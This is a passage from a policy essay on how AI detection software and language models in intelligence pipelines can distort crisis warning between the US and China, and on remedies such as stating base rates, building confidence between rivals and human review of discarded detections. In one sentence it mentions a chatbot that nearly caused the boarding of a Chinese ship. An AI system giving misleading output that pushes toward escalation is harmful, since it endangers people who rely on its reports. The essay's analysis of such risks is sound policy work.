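The main rulebook for US analysts is Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). It grew partly out of the intelligence failure over Iraq. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004, Congress required agencies to check whether their reports expressed uncertainty properly. The first version followed in 2007, and the director of national intelligence last reapproved the directive in June 2023, according to the official page *IC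 Analytic Standards*.

Directive 203 makes Sherman Kent's idea an official standard. "Likely" and "probable" both mean a 55 to 80 percent chance, "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent, and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 percent. Analysts must distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the evidence, and may not state both in the same sentence. Language models handled this distinction badly when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested them.

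The directive does not mention AI, machine scores or base rates. An analyst could follow all of it while reporting six launchers from a map, without knowing that the software displays every vehicle it scores at 0.60 or above. Two extra sentences would fix much of this:

- "The software counted six launchers, but its own scores imply about five."
- "In normal times, about 21 of every 22 alerts from this system are false."

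The second sentence uses the loose setting from the earlier example. For war between major powers, the briefing would have to give a wide range or state that the rate is unknown. The extra sentences also take up space in a short briefing, and a busy leader may skip them.

CSET recommends involving senior decision-makers in testing the systems they will rely on. This would take hours of their time, but a leader who has watched a system raise ten false alarms in an exercise will probably understand its error rate better than one who has only read the number. An article in The Cipher Brief criticizes the analytic standards for still being written for printed text, although leaders have read intelligence on tablets for more than a decade. When a reader taps a map symbol, a tablet could display the score and threshold behind it.

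### Looking for signs of a stand-down

Directive 203 already gives analysts a reason to look for signs of restraint, because it calls on them to assess plausible alternative explanations, identify indicators that would change their judgement, and work with intelligence collectors to fill gaps. A report that warns of an attack should therefore describe what a stand-down would look like and state whether anyone has checked for it.

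But Congress may be about to repeat RYAN's mistake. The Senate bill would set up a task force of up to 25 staff to develop common indicators of "any military aggression" by China against Taiwan. That section does not call for indicators that China is pulling back. The task force could add them itself, but its staff would have little reason to if Congress judges them only on warnings.

The main drawback of checking for more evidence is that it uses satellite time. At the imaginary missile base, the empty firing positions left the estimated chance of a withdrawal at 53 percent. If a satellite then photographs the whole home base, it has about a 42 percent chance of finding signs of a stand-down, which would raise the estimate to 89 percent. If it finds none, the estimate would fall to 27 percent. The leader learns a lot either way, but the satellite can't search for launchers elsewhere at the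 same time.

### Re-tuning the software and testing it on past crises

Retraining an anomaly detector on tense weeks could make it miss real preparations, so it is safer to keep the peacetime baseline and show a tense-period baseline next to it. In the earlier example with 500 indicators, the display might read "15 alerts today, compared with 5 on a typical calm day and 15 on a typical tense day."

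Someone has to decide when a crisis has begun, and there are few tense days from which to build a second baseline for crises. An opponent could also raise tensions on purpose so that the higher baseline hides its preparations.

ODNI's AI directive requires agencies to test for unexpected changes in performance, but each agency decides how often. Agencies must give at least 30 days' notice of planned changes that could seriously disrupt another agency's work, which is longer than the 13 days the Cuban missile crisis lasted. They need only give notice of unexpected changes "as soon as practicable", and by then a leader may already have acted on an alert from the altered system. Printing the system's current settings on each alert would avoid the delay.

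It is also unclear which of the minimum practices in the directive's risk rules still apply, because they come from National Security Memorandum 25, which the administration has since revoked.

Tests on past crises could show whether a system recognises restraint as well as threats. A good set would include attacks and also cases that did not lead directly to one, such as Gorbachev's troop cuts and Russia's build-up near Ukraine in spring 2021. To keep language models from recognising the cases, testers could use classified files that the models have probably never seen, and change the names and dates in them.

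Even a careful test would leave a lot of doubt. If a system interpreted 16 of 20 past crises correctly, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 56 to 94 percent. Such a test would be more useful for identifying a bad system than for confirming that a system is good. The Senate bill would also order research on how the agencies' use of AI could contribute to inadvertent escalation, and on what happens when an adversary's AI systems interact with American ones.

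### Choosing a response that fits the evidence

In May 2024, China held military exercises around Taiwan shortly after President Lai Ching-te's inauguration. In an RSIS commentary on warning and understanding, Dennis Phua points out that the exercises could have been political signalling, coercion, deterrence or preparation for conflict. Governments had to decide how to respond while all four explanations remained plausible.

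Phua proposes that procedures distinguish internal alerts, reversible readiness, visible military movements, public signalling and alliance commitments. The table applies his four questions to one example of each, all responses to an alert that six launchers have left their base, possibly to prepare for an attack.

| Response | Visible? | Reversible? | Creates commitments? | Narrows later options? |
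|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck the image and recall analysts | Probably not | Yes | No | No |
| Put bomber crews on shorter notice | Possibly | Yes | No | Slightly |
| Disperse the bombers | Yes | Yes, but the opponent has already seen it | Few | Yes, if the opponent disperses too |
| Warn the opponent in public | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Promise to fight alongside an ally | Probably | Hardly | Yes | Yes |

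A leader can start at the top of the table and move down as the evidence improves. That could slow the precaution loop.

The responses also call for different levels of evidence. Suppose a response causes a loss of *C* if the alert is false and prevents a loss of *B* if it is real. The response is worthwhile when the probability of danger is at least *C* / (*C* + *B*). If *C* is 0.1 and *B* is 10 for rechecking the image, the threshold is 1 percent. If *C* is 10 and *B* is 40 for dispersing the bombers, the threshold is 20 percent. In the earlier example, an alert in normal times meant a 4.5 percent chance of real preparations under the loose setting and 29 percent under the strict one. Rechecking is worthwhile under both settings but dispersal only under the strict one, so a leader who doesn't know the setting can't tell whether to disperse the bombers.

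Phua accepts that delay can be dangerous in some crises, and his proposed questions have not been tested. It can also be hard to judge what an opponent will see. The KGB's catalogue listed cars parked at the White House as a sign of war, so an opponent might notice even a recall of analysts.

### Confidence-building measures

Rival governments can also make misreadings less likely by agreeing on how to inform each other. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports ideas from a workshop that OpenAI and a Berkeley research lab organised. Confidence-building measures are steps that make states more predictable to each other. During the Cold War they included direct phone lines, invitations to watch military exercises, and rules for how rival navies should behave at sea.

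A hotline lets a government explain a movement that software might misinterpret. The Berlin crisis suggests that such private contact can work, but an opponent can also use a hotline to lie.

Advance notice of exercises would help analysts avoid mistaking them for the start of an attack. To keep a notice from getting lost, as Norway's did in 1995, governments could agree on a standard digital format that goes straight into the software that tracks launches. The software should still monitor an announced exercise, because a government could announce one to hide an attack.

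The workshop also proposed measures specific to AI, such as sharing information about incidents, marking where digital content came from, and running joint tabletop exercises. Marks on official videos could help a government prove that a video of its leader making threats is fake. Sharing information about incidents would be more awkward, since Washington would have had to tell Beijing that a chatbot nearly caused the boarding of a Chinese ship.

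Shoker and colleagues note that such measures are often voluntary, which makes them easier to start than a treaty but also easier to abandon. States also avoid agreements that reveal too much about their capabilities. However, research on making AI safer can be separate from research on making it more capable, so governments may be able to share their safety research without giving away their capabilities research.

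### What the United States and China have put in writing

In November 2024, after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, both governments published accounts affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of verification.

The next written commitments came from Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the technology, while the Chinese text uses "AI". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

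The quoted wording sets no deadline for reporting an incident and does not define one, so it is unclear whether the channel would cover an AI system that misreads a convoy. A government also can't report an AI incident until it knows AI was involved, so reliable internal labels showing where each government used AI would make the channel more useful.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterwards, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found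 no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

These commitments are mostly about who makes decisions and how governments talk to each other. None of the published wording covers how either side's software filters evidence about the other.

### The problem of secrecy

The main obstacle to agreements about the software itself is that telling an opponent what it can detect also helps the opponent hide.

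Suppose a light camouflage net lowers a launcher's score from 0.90 to 0.65, while a heavy net lowers it to 0.50 but takes hours to remove. An opponent that doesn't know the threshold must use heavy nets to be safe, so its launchers will be slow to fire. If it learns that the threshold is 0.70, it can use light nets and keep its launchers hidden and ready to fire.

A partial solution is for a country to tell its opponent how to make restraint visible without revealing how to evade detection. Country A could tell country B, "If you want us to know that your launchers have returned from the field, park them in the open at these bases for two days." This would not tell B what score a launcher must stay below to remain hidden. The 1991 START treaty had a similar arrangement, under which each side could ask the other to display mobile missile launchers in the open so that its satellites could see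 them.

This works only if the display is hard to fake. B could park decoys at the bases while the real launchers stayed near the border, so A might also ask for inspectors or close-up images. Displaying the launchers also makes them easier to attack, and a government that doubts its ability to retaliate may not accept that risk.

Governments can share some other information fairly safely. CSET suggests that the United States clarify the safeguards on its decision-support systems and encourage China to take similar precautions. Washington could, for example, disclose that a person always checks the original sensor data before a serious alert goes to the president. CSET also recommends restraint in attacking an opponent's AI systems when an attack could cause escalation. A promise of such restraint would help keep an opponent's channels open to an offer of peace but would be very hard to verify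 in advance.

### Why human control does not restore missing evidence

Keeping a human in charge of the decision is the most popular remedy. It protects against a machine starting a war by itself, but much less against misleading intelligence. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, point out that when AI only supports a decision, people still have the final say but may defer to its outputs. They argue that language models make this worse because they seem to reason and seek the truth but only imitate these abilities.

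Even a leader who never defers to a machine can't recover evidence that the pipeline has dropped. Suppose an opponent is as likely as not to have withdrawn its launchers. The pipeline reports 30 percent of real withdrawals and never reports a false one. If the leader hears nothing, the chance of a withdrawal is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.41

Better judgment and more time can't make up for the missing information. To improve on 41 percent, someone has to go back to the original images or collect new ones.

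Human review therefore has to begin earlier, with the material the software rejects. ODNI's AI directive requires that intelligence staff be able to challenge and reject AI findings, but it doesn't specifically require anyone to look at what the software left out. Its performance audits could include a check of that material. If the software discards 10,000 detections a day, an analyst could check a random 200 of them. Finding four real vehicles would suggest that the software had missed about 200 that day, though the true number could plausibly be from about 50 to 500.

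The check would take up analysts' time when they are busiest, and most of what they looked at would be rocks and sheds. But the leader would learn roughly how much the map leaves out, and the staff could do the check without revealing anything to the opponent.
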